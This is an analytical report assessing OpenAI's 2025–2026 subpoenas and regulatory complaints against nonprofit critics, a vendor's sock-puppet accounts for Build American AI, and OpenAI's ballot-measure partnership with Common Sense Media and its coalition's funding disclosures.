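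Recipients spent time and money on the demands even when they refused them. Encode, which had three full-time employees, found lawyers who worked for free, and Calvin estimated that this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

Compliance would have exposed other people too. The Midas Project's report drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and the group held private information about people who had signed its open letter to the company. Encode's records on SB 53 included messages with legislators and former OpenAI staff. Because the bill protects whistleblowers, some people who had spoken to Encode about it may have had particular reason to fear their employer reading what they said.

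### OpenAI's explanation and a dissent from inside

Calvin made the subpoena's SB 53 request public on 10 October 2025, after Governor Newsom had signed the bill. Kwon replied the same day that OpenAI was defending itself against a competitor who wanted to damage it for financial gain. Encode had been one of the first outside groups to support Musk in court, through an amicus brief, a written argument from a non-party. Kwon wrote that Encode's funding "has not been fully disclosed" and that it was surprising for a safety group to side with Musk. OpenAI therefore wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone with a commercial interest in harming the company.

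Kwon said that subpoenas are a routine way to gather facts, and that they carry no penalty and imply no fault. He said that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that OpenAI had been told the server who visited Calvin's home called ahead to arrange a time. In a second post, he wrote that the other groups had run campaigns supporting Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that this raised questions about their funding and possible coordination. He also defended the word "all" in the SB 53 request as standard language that lawyers on each side later narrow through negotiation.

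OpenAI attorney Ann O'Leary gave a broader reason, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. She said the main goal was transparency about who funded the groups and whether those backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, disagreed in public. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great", acknowledged that saying so might risk his career, and said the views were his own. He accepted that Musk was "out to get us" and that OpenAI should join debates on AI law. But he thought there was enough public material to fight Musk with, and warned against conduct that would make OpenAI "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

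Achiam compared the episode to a crisis in 2024 over exit agreements, when the public learned that OpenAI could threaten departing employees' equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI reversed that policy after the outcry. He thought dangerous uses of power come from many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges. His dissent is useful evidence because he supported the company's mission and had something to lose by speaking. He did not claim to know why OpenAI's lawyers drafted the requests as they did.

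### Five questions to ask of a legal demand

An assessor can judge a demand on a critic by asking five questions:

1. Do the documents bear on a claim or defence in the lawsuit?
2. Does the demand cover more than that claim or defence requires?
3. Would a simpler question, or a question to someone else, have produced the answer?
4. Who pays for the response, and can they afford it?
5. Does the demand take in the recipient's work on public policy?

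The first four follow the federal rules on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side gathers evidence. Those rules limit requests to material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case, and require lawyers to avoid placing an undue burden on outsiders. The last draws on the First Amendment. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a party seeking a campaign's internal strategy papers must show they are highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and must tailor the request carefully. That protection is fairly narrow and may not extend to a campaigner's messages to legislators.

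A company can fail this test without breaking the rules. A judge usually sees a subpoena only if someone contests it, and by then the recipient has paid for legal advice.

**Relevance.** James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how whether Musk funded the nonprofits would be relevant, given how speculative the links looked. That seems too strict, because the judge had allowed the harassment counterclaims to proceed and hidden payments from Musk would have supported them. Even Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who became a critic of the restructuring, accepted that OpenAI could seek information from outsiders about the alleged harassment if its requests were well-founded and narrow.

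OpenAI had stronger grounds for suspecting some recipients of ties to Musk than others. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on AI safety in 2015, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to ask whether he was still involved. Encode had at least filed a brief in the case. Page wrote that LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had not filed one, and that all three, like Encode, had publicly criticised Musk. OpenAI said it suspected these three because they opposed its restructuring, but many people with no connection to Musk also opposed it.

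O'Leary's explanation goes beyond the lawsuit, because whether a critic's donors own shares in another AI company has no clear bearing on whether Musk harassed OpenAI. The public does have an interest in knowing who funds groups that lobby, and under the OECD's standard, governments should require that disclosure. OpenAI could have pressed for it by publicly asking the groups to name their donors or by supporting a disclosure law that applied to everyone, including groups on the industry's side such as Build American AI.

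**Breadth.** The table compares what OpenAI asked Encode for with what the counterclaims could have justified.

| What OpenAI requested | Connection to the lawsuit | What a narrow request would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's role in founding Encode, his gifts to it, and his involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Direct | Much the same |
| Dealings with Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Zuckerberg about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Direct for Musk, weaker for the others | Contact with Musk or people acting for him |
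| All documents about the 2025 bid or any other bid for OpenAI | Direct for Musk's bid | Contact with Musk's group of bidders |
| Every funder, with amounts and dates | Only if a funder was acting for Musk | Money from Musk or his intermediaries |
| All documents about OpenAI's governance or structure | Slight | Documents showing Musk's involvement in Encode's campaign |
| All documents about SB 53 | None, unless Musk was involved | Documents showing Musk's involvement in work on the bill |

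Kwon's point about standard language is partly right, since lawyers often start by asking for more than they expect to get. But the SB 53 request is hard to read as a question about Musk. It covers all documents on the bill, *including* any that show his involvement, so his involvement is only one part of what OpenAI wanted. If Calvin is right that OpenAI never answered Encode's objection, the negotiation that was supposed to narrow the request did not happen.

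OpenAI had several less burdensome ways to ask about Musk. Musk was a party to the lawsuit, so OpenAI could demand records of any payments from him. It could also have asked each group for a signed statement about its links to him. Johnston said he would gladly have answered that question. Bell told Field that the San Francisco Foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena and told them it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. Page said that Encode's brief included information about who had funded it.

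OpenAI could reasonably have doubted some of these answers. Musk might have withheld records or paid through an intermediary, and a group with something to hide could give a false denial. These risks would justify a follow-up demand for records of specific payments once a particular answer looked doubtful, but not an initial demand for every document a critic held about OpenAI's structure.

**Cost.** Grimmelmann said that searching for so many documents would be expensive for the nonprofits, and that fighting the subpoenas in court would cost just as much. He suggested that OpenAI, then worth about $500 billion, could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees. Federal rules protect people and groups outside a lawsuit from significant expense when a judge orders them to produce documents, but this does little for a group that pays lawyers to fight a subpoena and wins. OpenAI's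 lawyers should also have expected the burden to fall unevenly, since one recipient had a single employee and another was an established foundation.

**Policy advocacy.** The demands on Encode and LASST fail this question most clearly. AB 501 had some connection to the case because it concerned the restructuring that Musk was suing over, but SB 53 and SB 1047 were safety bills with no connection to it. Encode received the demand for its papers on SB 53 while legislators were still considering the bill, in the same month that OpenAI asked Newsom for an exemption from the bill's central duties. If Encode had complied, OpenAI would have obtained its opponent's correspondence with legislators during the debate over the bill.

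Kwon wrote that the subpoena was "not about opposition to regulation or SB53". But he said in the same post that OpenAI had long been asking who funded Encode's efforts on both the lawsuit and SB 53. So OpenAI was interested in the funding of a lobbying campaign as well as in Musk's lawsuit, and the reference to the bill was probably deliberate.

A request limited to Musk, his money and his intermediaries would have passed all five questions for the Future of Life Institute and probably for Encode. It would have been harder to justify for the groups that had only campaigned against the restructuring, though a short request would have placed little burden on them. The demands OpenAI sent partly pass the first question and fail the other four.

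### What happened in court

The most often repeated judicial criticism of OpenAI's discovery came from a dispute about Musk's takeover bid. Field reports that in August 2025, a judge who had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's efforts to acquire the company said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. On 29 August, a magistrate judge, who handles pre-trial disputes, blocked further discovery on the bid and any part Meta or Zuckerberg had played in it. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that the judge ruled this evidence must wait.

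The judge's criticism supports the view that OpenAI's requests in the case were too broad, but the judge was not deciding whether the nonprofits had to answer their subpoenas. Calvin cited the criticism in his account, and thezvi overstated it by treating it as a rebuke for the demands on Encode. The ruling does weaken OpenAI's case for asking the nonprofits about the bid or Meta after 29 August. The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on 2 October, eight days before Kwon wrote that discovery was closed.

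Press accounts mention no motion by OpenAI to enforce its subpoenas for the nonprofits' documents, and none by a nonprofit to quash one. Kwon said in October that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, and added, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." A party that badly wants documents can go to court for them, as X and xAI did against OpenAI in a separate case in January 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2026).

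OpenAI has not publicly shown that Musk was behind any of the seven groups' campaigns. Musk's 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute is a link, but it came about nine years before the lawsuit. Encode, The Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation all denied receiving funding from him. Their denials are credible but untested, since OpenAI did not obtain the records that might have confirmed or contradicted them.

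OpenAI continued to accuse Musk himself. In April 2026 Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk's "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). On its website, OpenAI alleges that Musk and his intermediaries led a smear campaign and that Musk coordinated with Zuckerberg. Even if both allegations are true, they do not show that any particular nonprofit took part.

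The trial did not settle the matter either. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), though the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact.

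The verdict was a clear win for OpenAI, but it rested on the timing of Musk's claims. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict did not show that the nonprofits were wrong about the restructuring. The trial covered only three of Musk's dozens of claims, and other claims and counterclaims were still unresolved, according to Local News Matters. The jury therefore made no finding on the harassment allegations that had given OpenAI its best reason to question the nonprofits.

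### How much the episode says about intent

Calvin and Johnston believe OpenAI meant to intimidate them. The timing fits, since Encode was fighting for SB 53 and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve the restructuring. The choice of recipients also fits. By Kwon's account, OpenAI picked several of them because they had campaigned against its plans.

The delivery at Calvin's home is weaker evidence than the attention it received suggests. Personal delivery is normal for a subpoena addressed to an individual. In the same lawsuit, Musk's side tried 11 times to serve one on a former OpenAI executive before a judge allowed delivery by FedEx (Eslinger, 2025, *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'*). OpenAI's decision to subpoena Calvin and Johnston personally, as well as their organisations, is stronger evidence. Johnston said the two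 subpoenas he received were identical, so the second could add pressure but very little information.

Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this. But he also offered a less sinister explanation: OpenAI may have hired lawyers who are always this aggressive and failed to supervise them. An earlier ruling lends this some support. *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* (Keckley, 2025) reports that in February 2025 a judge in a copyright case rejected OpenAI's request for a "broad swath of information" from a lawsuit between Meta and a group of authors, finding it out of proportion to OpenAI's needs. OpenAI's overbroad demands were therefore not limited to small critics.

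OpenAI's failure to pursue the documents is ambiguous evidence of its motive. If it wanted only to burden its critics, it had no need to go further once the subpoenas had arrived. But if it was set on wearing them down, it could have filed motions for months, and it apparently did not. It may simply have decided that the documents were not worth the bad publicity, or that it would lose.

Careless supervision would explain how the subpoenas were first drafted better than it explains why OpenAI then defended them. Once the requests were public, Kwon could have withdrawn the one about SB 53 or said that the lawyers had gone too far, but he defended the subpoenas twice. From then on, OpenAI was responsible for them as a company, even if no executive had read them before they went out.

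OpenAI's conduct was milder than some of what Musk's companies have done. Grimmelmann compared the subpoenas to X's lawsuits against nonprofits that criticized it, but a suit for damages threatens a small group's survival in a way that a demand for documents usually does not. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech, and a federal judge dismissed the case the next year, finding that it was about punishing the group's speech. X was not yet part of xAI then.

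The subpoenas also did not silence OpenAI's critics. SB 53 became law, and Calvin and Johnston both later attacked the company more publicly than before. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that a week after the verdict, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI executives' investments in one of the company's suppliers. Any groups that decided to keep quiet, though, would be much harder to find.

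The evidence is strong enough to conclude that OpenAI placed an unjustified burden on several critics because of positions they had taken in public. That is a failure of restraint, even if OpenAI sincerely suspected that Musk was behind the critics. The public record does not settle the more serious charge that OpenAI's leaders also wanted to frighten the groups. The best evidence of their intent would be OpenAI's instructions to its lawyers, which attorney-client privilege normally keeps confidential.

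## Judging accusations against critics

A subpoena can force a critic to hand over documents. An accusation has no legal force, but it can drive away a small group's donors and damage its standing with legislators. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed critics while also accusing them of hiding their backers.

A company must be free to say that a critic is wrong, or that a rival is secretly paying for the criticism, if that is true. Such an accusation is responsible if the accuser:

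1. has evidence for it at the time;
2. uses a channel that can check it, such as a regulator or a court;
3. answers the critic's argument as well;
4. corrects the record if the accusation proves wrong.

The first condition follows from the Erb duty to argue in good faith and from evidence. The evidence needed depends on the claim. A company needs only a reasonable suspicion to ask a group who funds it, but it needs far more to state that a particular person does. The third condition exists because a critic can be right even if someone is paying them. Anonymous accusers almost always fail the fourth, because nobody can hold an unknown person responsible for correcting an error.

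### Two complaints to California's regulator

California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) enforces the state's Political Reform Act, which covers lobbying and campaign disclosure. OpenAI's first complaint to the FPPC was about the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), which had backed AB 501, a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

The dispute began with a letter from OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Governor Newsom. Politico (2025) reported in May that she had suggested CANI was echoing Musk's arguments in court. CANI denied that Musk financed it. In July OpenAI went to the FPPC and accused the group of breaking state lobbying laws and hiding ties to Musk. OpenAI had by then tried to subpoena CANI about its funding, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025).

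The published evidence for a link to Musk is weak. Many people with no connection to Musk made the same argument against the restructuring, so CANI's use of it is little evidence of a link. OpenAI also pointed to the address of CANI's chair, Jeffrey Gardner, who lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that their street used to be called Tesla Street, The Decoder reported. OpenAI could have learned this by asking them, as the newspaper did.

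Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* reports that OpenAI called Gardner, who teaches people to pass the law school entrance test, a "prop" for hiding an opponent's identity. It also reports that on a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, an OpenAI representative suggested that competitors were funding them and asked those backers to reveal themselves.

The lobbying allegation is different because whether CANI registered and reported as the law requires is a factual question, and the FPPC is the right body to answer it. CANI had kept its backers private, which gave OpenAI a fair reason to ask about them. So the complaint meets the second condition, and its lobbying half may meet the first, although O'Leary's published remarks do not specify the alleged violations. The claim about Musk does not meet the first condition on the public evidence. On the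 third condition, OpenAI did eventually address the substance of the criticism. The agreement it signed with California's attorney general that October left its nonprofit in control of the business. Neither The Decoder nor Gizmodo mentions any retraction of the remark about Gardner.

In the second complaint, in February 2026, OpenAI asked the FPPC to investigate the technology industry connections of Alexander Oldham, a private citizen from the East Bay who had filed two ballot measures on AI. SFist (2026) reports that Oldham called himself a "nobody" who had worked for his family's small boat-charter business and had once hoped to make films. OpenAI also questioned whether he was connected to CANI, which was behind a separate AI measure. Poornima Ramarao, the mother of the late OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji, had filed that measure on the same day Oldham filed his. Oldham said he had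 never heard of CANI.

According to SFist, Anthropic said it had no association with Oldham's measures and opposed them, and it objected to "what appears to be a personal attack on one of our employees".

OpenAI had some reason to ask who was backing an unknown proponent, because qualifying a measure for the California ballot usually takes millions of dollars. The shared filing date also justified a question, but it was weak evidence of a shared backer. OpenAI could have waited for disclosure, since a campaign that raised money to gather signatures would have had to report its donors to the state. A backer might have hidden behind an intermediary, but OpenAI would then have had a specific payment to complain about.

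Oldham withdrew both measures, saying he had been naive to try. SFist attributes the withdrawal to pressure from OpenAI. The withdrawal does not settle whether Oldham was a private citizen frightened by a large company or a front for a hidden sponsor, since either would behave this way.

Press accounts of the two complaints, published within a few months of each filing, mention no decision by the FPPC. Other cases suggest that a decision can take a long time. An investigation of Govern For California, a nonprofit that tries to counter organised labour's influence in Sacramento, lasted about two years and ended with a one-paragraph letter clearing the group (CalMatters, 2025). A complaint that took that long to resolve would have outlasted the campaign for the November 2026 ballot.

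### Why a complaint is not intimidation by default

Critics of AI companies also complain to regulators. The Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission against two of Leading the Future's super PACs. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI has asked California's attorney general several times to investigate OpenAI, as Russell reported. A rule that treated complaints as intimidation would also condemn these groups. If the rule applied only to companies, it would depend on who complained rather than on their conduct.

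Disclosure laws also depend on complaints. Regulators cannot watch every lobbying group, and competitors and opponents have the strongest reason to notice a missing report. A complaint gives the accused some protection that a press campaign does not, because an official can dismiss it. In a case unrelated to AI, the Fair Political Practices Commission told an accused man's lawyer that it had investigated a sworn complaint and found insufficient evidence of a violation (*No Action Closure Letter re FPPC No. 2025-00766*, 2026). Such a letter ends a case without showing that the accuser acted in bad faith.

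An assessor should presume that a complaint is legitimate and look for specific reasons to doubt it. These include an allegation outside the regulator's authority that was included to attract bad press, a central claim with no evidence, personal remarks about people marginal to the case, and repeated complaints against the same small target.

The Campaign Legal Center's complaint has none of these features. Its central figure is over 90% of the super PACs' spending, according to Birnbaum's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), and anyone can check it against the committees' own filings. OpenAI's request that two attorneys general investigate Musk also raises little concern, because Musk can afford lawyers and the bid for OpenAI that Jason Kwon complained of is a matter of record.

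The CANI complaint shows two warning signs: the unsupported claim about Musk and the remark about Gardner. The Oldham complaint mainly shows thin evidence against someone with few resources. Together, the complaints support a finding that OpenAI accuses critics too readily, but they do not show that it filed either one to frighten someone.

### The anonymous accounts

Accusations made through a regulator at least carry the accuser's name. In June 2026 The Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed several anonymous accounts on X, and Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, admitted that one of its vendors was behind them. Transformer described them as sock puppets, accounts whose operators pretend to be someone else. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign page urging politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money, says that one account used the name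 "Jonathan Doomer" to pose as an activist and call for political violence.

If that description is right, the account manufactured evidence that AI safety campaigners are dangerous, which is worse than making an unsupported accusation. Readers would have taken the posts themselves as proof. No regulator or court could test a claim made this way, and the victims had nobody to ask for a correction until reporters identified the source.

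Build American AI is responsible for the accounts even if its staff never saw the posts. An organisation that hires a vendor to influence the public has to know what the vendor is doing. Blaming the vendor explains how the deception happened but doesn't excuse it. In an earlier case, an agency that paid influencers to spread messages about China for a campaign linked to Leading the Future told Lorenz that it reported directly to Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders.

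The donors are further removed from the posts. Greg Brockman gave money to a super PAC, Leading the Future, which funded a nonprofit, which hired a vendor. The attribution rule adopted for money counts his gift alongside OpenAI's own spending, but that does not make him answerable for every post. No published evidence shows that he or the other large donors knew about the accounts. Donors can fairly be judged on whether, after the exposure, they objected publicly, asked for a full list of the accounts, or gave again without doing either. Anthropic would face the same questions if Public First Action, which it funds, hired a vendor that did this.

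OpenAI set itself a standard days before the admission, when it told groups that campaign on AI not to use astroturfing in a statement on 1 June. In the comments it then gave Transformer, OpenAI denied any involvement with Build American AI but did not address the accounts. OpenAI had little to lose by saying that Build American AI had broken the standard, and doing so would have counted in its favour.

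Other attacks are harder to trace. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* found that the news site The Wire by Acutus was publishing AI-generated articles attacking the industry's critics. A supposed reporter named Michael Chen had emailed Encode's Nathan Calvin for comment on a Tennessee bill, but searches turned up no such person at the site. The article also reports links between the site and Targeted Victory, a consultancy that works for the super PAC Leading the Future. Its author, Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, has a stake in the matter, and he writes in his headline only that the super PAC "appears" to be funding the site. Inventing a reporter is deceptive regardless of who is paying, but an assessor should not attribute the site to a donor on this evidence.

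In September 2026 a former Anthropic employee's resignation thread drew wide attention to AI risk, and attacks on safety advocates rose sharply. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. He traced much of the activity to accounts tied to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz and groups including Leading the Future, but also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties. His data show who posted and when, but a surge after a major news event could come from coordination or from many people reacting to the same story.

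Developers are sometimes the targets of paid influencer campaigns. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified at least two dozen AI-related campaigns that an influencer marketing firm, Urban Legend, appears to have run. One of the most common themes was that OpenAI and Anthropic are "woke". Only one post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. An assessor who blamed developers for every paid attack in AI politics would be blaming OpenAI for campaigns that targeted it.

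### The other developers

Meta has the clearest precedent, though it predates the period assessed here. In 2018 The New York Times revealed that the company, then called Facebook, had hired Definers Public Affairs, a firm that encouraged reporters to look into financial links between the investor George Soros and a coalition of Facebook's critics. Soros's foundation had funded some of the coalition's members, so the claim had more basis than OpenAI's about Tesla Place. But the firm passed the claim to reporters privately, and the claim did not address the coalition's argument. Facebook dropped the firm after the report. In 2022 The Washington Post reported that Meta had paid Targeted Victory to turn public opinion against its competitor TikTok.

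The nearest case for xAI is X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, filed before X and xAI merged. X at least made its accusations in court, where they could be tested. When Anthropic complained of a personal attack on an employee, it was defending against someone else's claim.

Reporters have followed OpenAI and Leading the Future far more closely on this subject than other developers. Google should therefore get no finding, good or bad, until someone has searched regulators' complaint files and local reporting for mentions of it. The entries for Anthropic, Meta and xAI in 2025 and 2026 are provisional for the same reason.

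### Accusations by officials

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in the same week that Kwon defended the subpoenas. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates* covered both, and safety groups told TechCrunch they saw the two as the industry's latest attempt to intimidate them. But Sacks was a White House adviser, and he was accusing a developer. Without evidence that OpenAI prompted him, his accusation should not be counted as part of OpenAI's conduct.

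Sacks was not the first official to make this charge. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks went further in November and blamed public dislike of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". AI safety advocacy does receive a lot of money, but safety groups having rich donors is not evidence that the public's dislike of AI is insincere.

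Officials, unlike companies, can also threaten critics with prosecution. *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports a Justice Department warning that people who further a foreign power's goals through public activity, including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein links the warning to the administration's belief that China is funding opposition to data centres. A developer shares responsibility for such an accusation only if the developer requested it, supplied material for it or repeated it.

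### The same test for critics

On 9 April 2025, the day OpenAI filed its counterclaims against Musk, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent California's attorney general the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They accused OpenAI of letting its charitable assets be "diverted for private profit" and asked him to step in.

The petitioners meet the first two conditions. OpenAI had itself announced its restructuring plans, so the main facts were public, and the attorney general supervises charities and could demand records. The petitioners also meet the third, because their accusation was about what OpenAI was doing, not about who was paying it. But they stated as fact that OpenAI had already failed to protect its assets, which no official had found. The attorneys general of California and Delaware later let the restructuring go ahead on conditions, without making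 such a finding.

Critics' later statements are relevant to the fourth condition. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreement, acknowledges that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control. It notes that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board about six weeks before the deadline for adding an independent director, and suggests, based only on the timing, that the appointment was a publicity move. That insinuation is about as well supported as OpenAI's suspicion of Oldham, though OpenAI can easily defend itself.

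Other critics do worse by saying or implying that OpenAI itself paid. The public record supports a link through the Brockmans' gifts, but not a finding that the company paid. In May, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) described the network around Build American AI as funded by OpenAI, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. In September, the Campaign Legal Center named OpenAI itself as a donor in its total for the industry. QuitGPT says that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built Leading the Future, and kept saying so after OpenAI's denial in June. Its own page correctly identifies the donors as OpenAI's president and a co-founder of Palantir, so QuitGPT knew when it wrote the slogan that the donors were individuals, not the companies.

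## Judging cooperation with advocacy groups

Companies also work with advocacy groups, sometimes ones they had opposed months earlier. OpenAI's partnership with Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, began as a dispute over a California bill and ended with both supporting a new law. In between, OpenAI paid for a coalition, and some of the groups it tried to recruit say nobody told them who was paying.

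### From a veto to a joint ballot measure

In 2025 Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, a bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on companion chatbots, which can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user. The bill would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of sexually explicit exchanges with a child. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology interests opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*. Governor Newsom vetoed it that October. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but warned that it might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots at all.

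Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, then proposed a ballot measure that copied much of AB 1064 and went further, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI filed a competing measure that largely restated existing law, CalMatters reported. Ballotpedia (2025) noted that both measures had a clause under which, if both passed, the one with more votes would cancel the other. OpenAI could therefore have used a mild measure to defeat a strict one, but the clause is weak evidence that it meant to, because Steyer's measure had the same clause.

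On 9 January 2026 the two sides announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said that it had written the text, that competing measures would confuse voters, and that it would pursue every route to protect children, including the legislature. OpenAI wanted its partner's reputation as well as its ideas. Chris Lehane of OpenAI candidly told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was vital to OpenAI's "societal license" to operate.

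Some of Common Sense Media's allies felt abandoned. John Bennett directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which campaigns for technology regulation. He complained in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out groups that had been lobbying together for strong laws. Common Sense Media replied that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, but did not answer the specific criticisms.

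### What the merged measure would have changed

On 18 March a coalition of child-safety, civil society and technology policy groups wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure completely. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, the coalition objected that the protections were too narrow, that the measure limited families' ability to sue, and that a company facing lawsuits over teenage suicides should not write the rules. Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) had already made the first two points to legislators in a clause-by-clause letter of 4 February.

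The table compares the measure with the bill before it and the law that followed. The AB 1064 entry on lawsuits is based on the bill tracker Legiplex's summary of an earlier draft.

| | AB 1064 (vetoed 2025) | Merged measure (January 2026) | SB 1119 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection | No companion chatbots for children if foreseeably capable of listed harms | Risk assessments and safeguards, mostly tied to severe physical injury | Risk assessments, and reasonable measures to prevent listed harmful outputs |
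| Psychological harm | Partly, through the listed behaviours | Outside the definition of severe harm, though some clauses address manipulation | Included, if severe and foreseeable (June text) |
| Families' right to sue over the new duties | Yes, for actual harm | No, only the attorney general could enforce them | Yes, for breaches of several central duties |
| Votes needed to amend it later | Majority of legislators | Two-thirds of each house | Majority of legislators |

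The objection about narrowness is mostly right. The text filed with the state, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), defined severe harm as "significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm, or threats of violence". Because the required risk assessments and parental alerts both depended on that definition, a company would not have had to assess whether its chatbot might leave a child deeply depressed but physically unhurt. But other clauses required reasonable steps against explicit sexual content, emotional dependence and content that encouraged eating disorders, so Bennett and colleagues went too far in writing that the protections applied only to severe harms.

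Under a 2025 law, SB 243, people injured by a breach of California's existing chatbot rules can sue for damages. The measure kept that right but gave the attorney general sole power to enforce its new rules, with penalties of $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information. Families could still have sued under other state laws, so the measure would not have ended wrongful-death suits like those OpenAI already faced. However, the clause that preserved those suits covered only people suing as individuals, which left class actions in doubt. EPIC's summary is accurate unless readers take it to mean that families would have lost every route to court.

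At least one of Bennett and colleagues' other objections looks mistaken. They thought OpenAI would probably escape the measure's limits on selling children's data because it was a nonprofit, but a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control runs ChatGPT.

Common Sense Media gave way on the rule for amendments. Steyer's original measure would have let a simple majority of legislators change it, while OpenAI's required two-thirds. The merged measure used OpenAI's rule and allowed only changes consistent with the measure's purposes. Common Sense Media also gave up AB 1064's outright prohibition. In return, OpenAI accepted duties that went well beyond existing law, including annual independent audits and a ban on advertising targeted at children.

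### What OpenAI disclosed, and to whom

OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the measure through a committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. On 22 January the company's policy executive Ann O'Leary signed OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state form that gave the committee's full name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety". Anyone who searched the state's records could find the link to OpenAI, and the partnership with Common Sense Media had been in the news for two weeks.

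Several child-safety groups that the coalition approached gave a different account in interviews with the San Francisco Standard, which published its report on 1 April. According to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily Backed by OpenAI*, they said the coalition left OpenAI out of its outreach messages and its website. Mysterium VPN, a software company whose blog summarised the same report, adds that emails in February described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". The coalition launched publicly on 17 March and asked groups to endorse a list of policy priorities, again without making OpenAI's role clear to some of them. The Standard found that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder.

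Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* that at least two organisations withdrew their support when they found out about OpenAI's involvement. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join after learning of it. One unnamed nonprofit leader stopped short of calling the organisers liars but described their emails as "pretty misleading".

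This account rests largely on one newspaper's interviews, and OpenAI had not answered Gizmodo's request for comment when the article appeared. Some later coverage also exaggerated. Wilkins's headline implies that OpenAI had been funding the nonprofits' own work, but the reporting concerns the coalition's money. "Secretly" is also too strong, because OpenAI's name was in a public filing.

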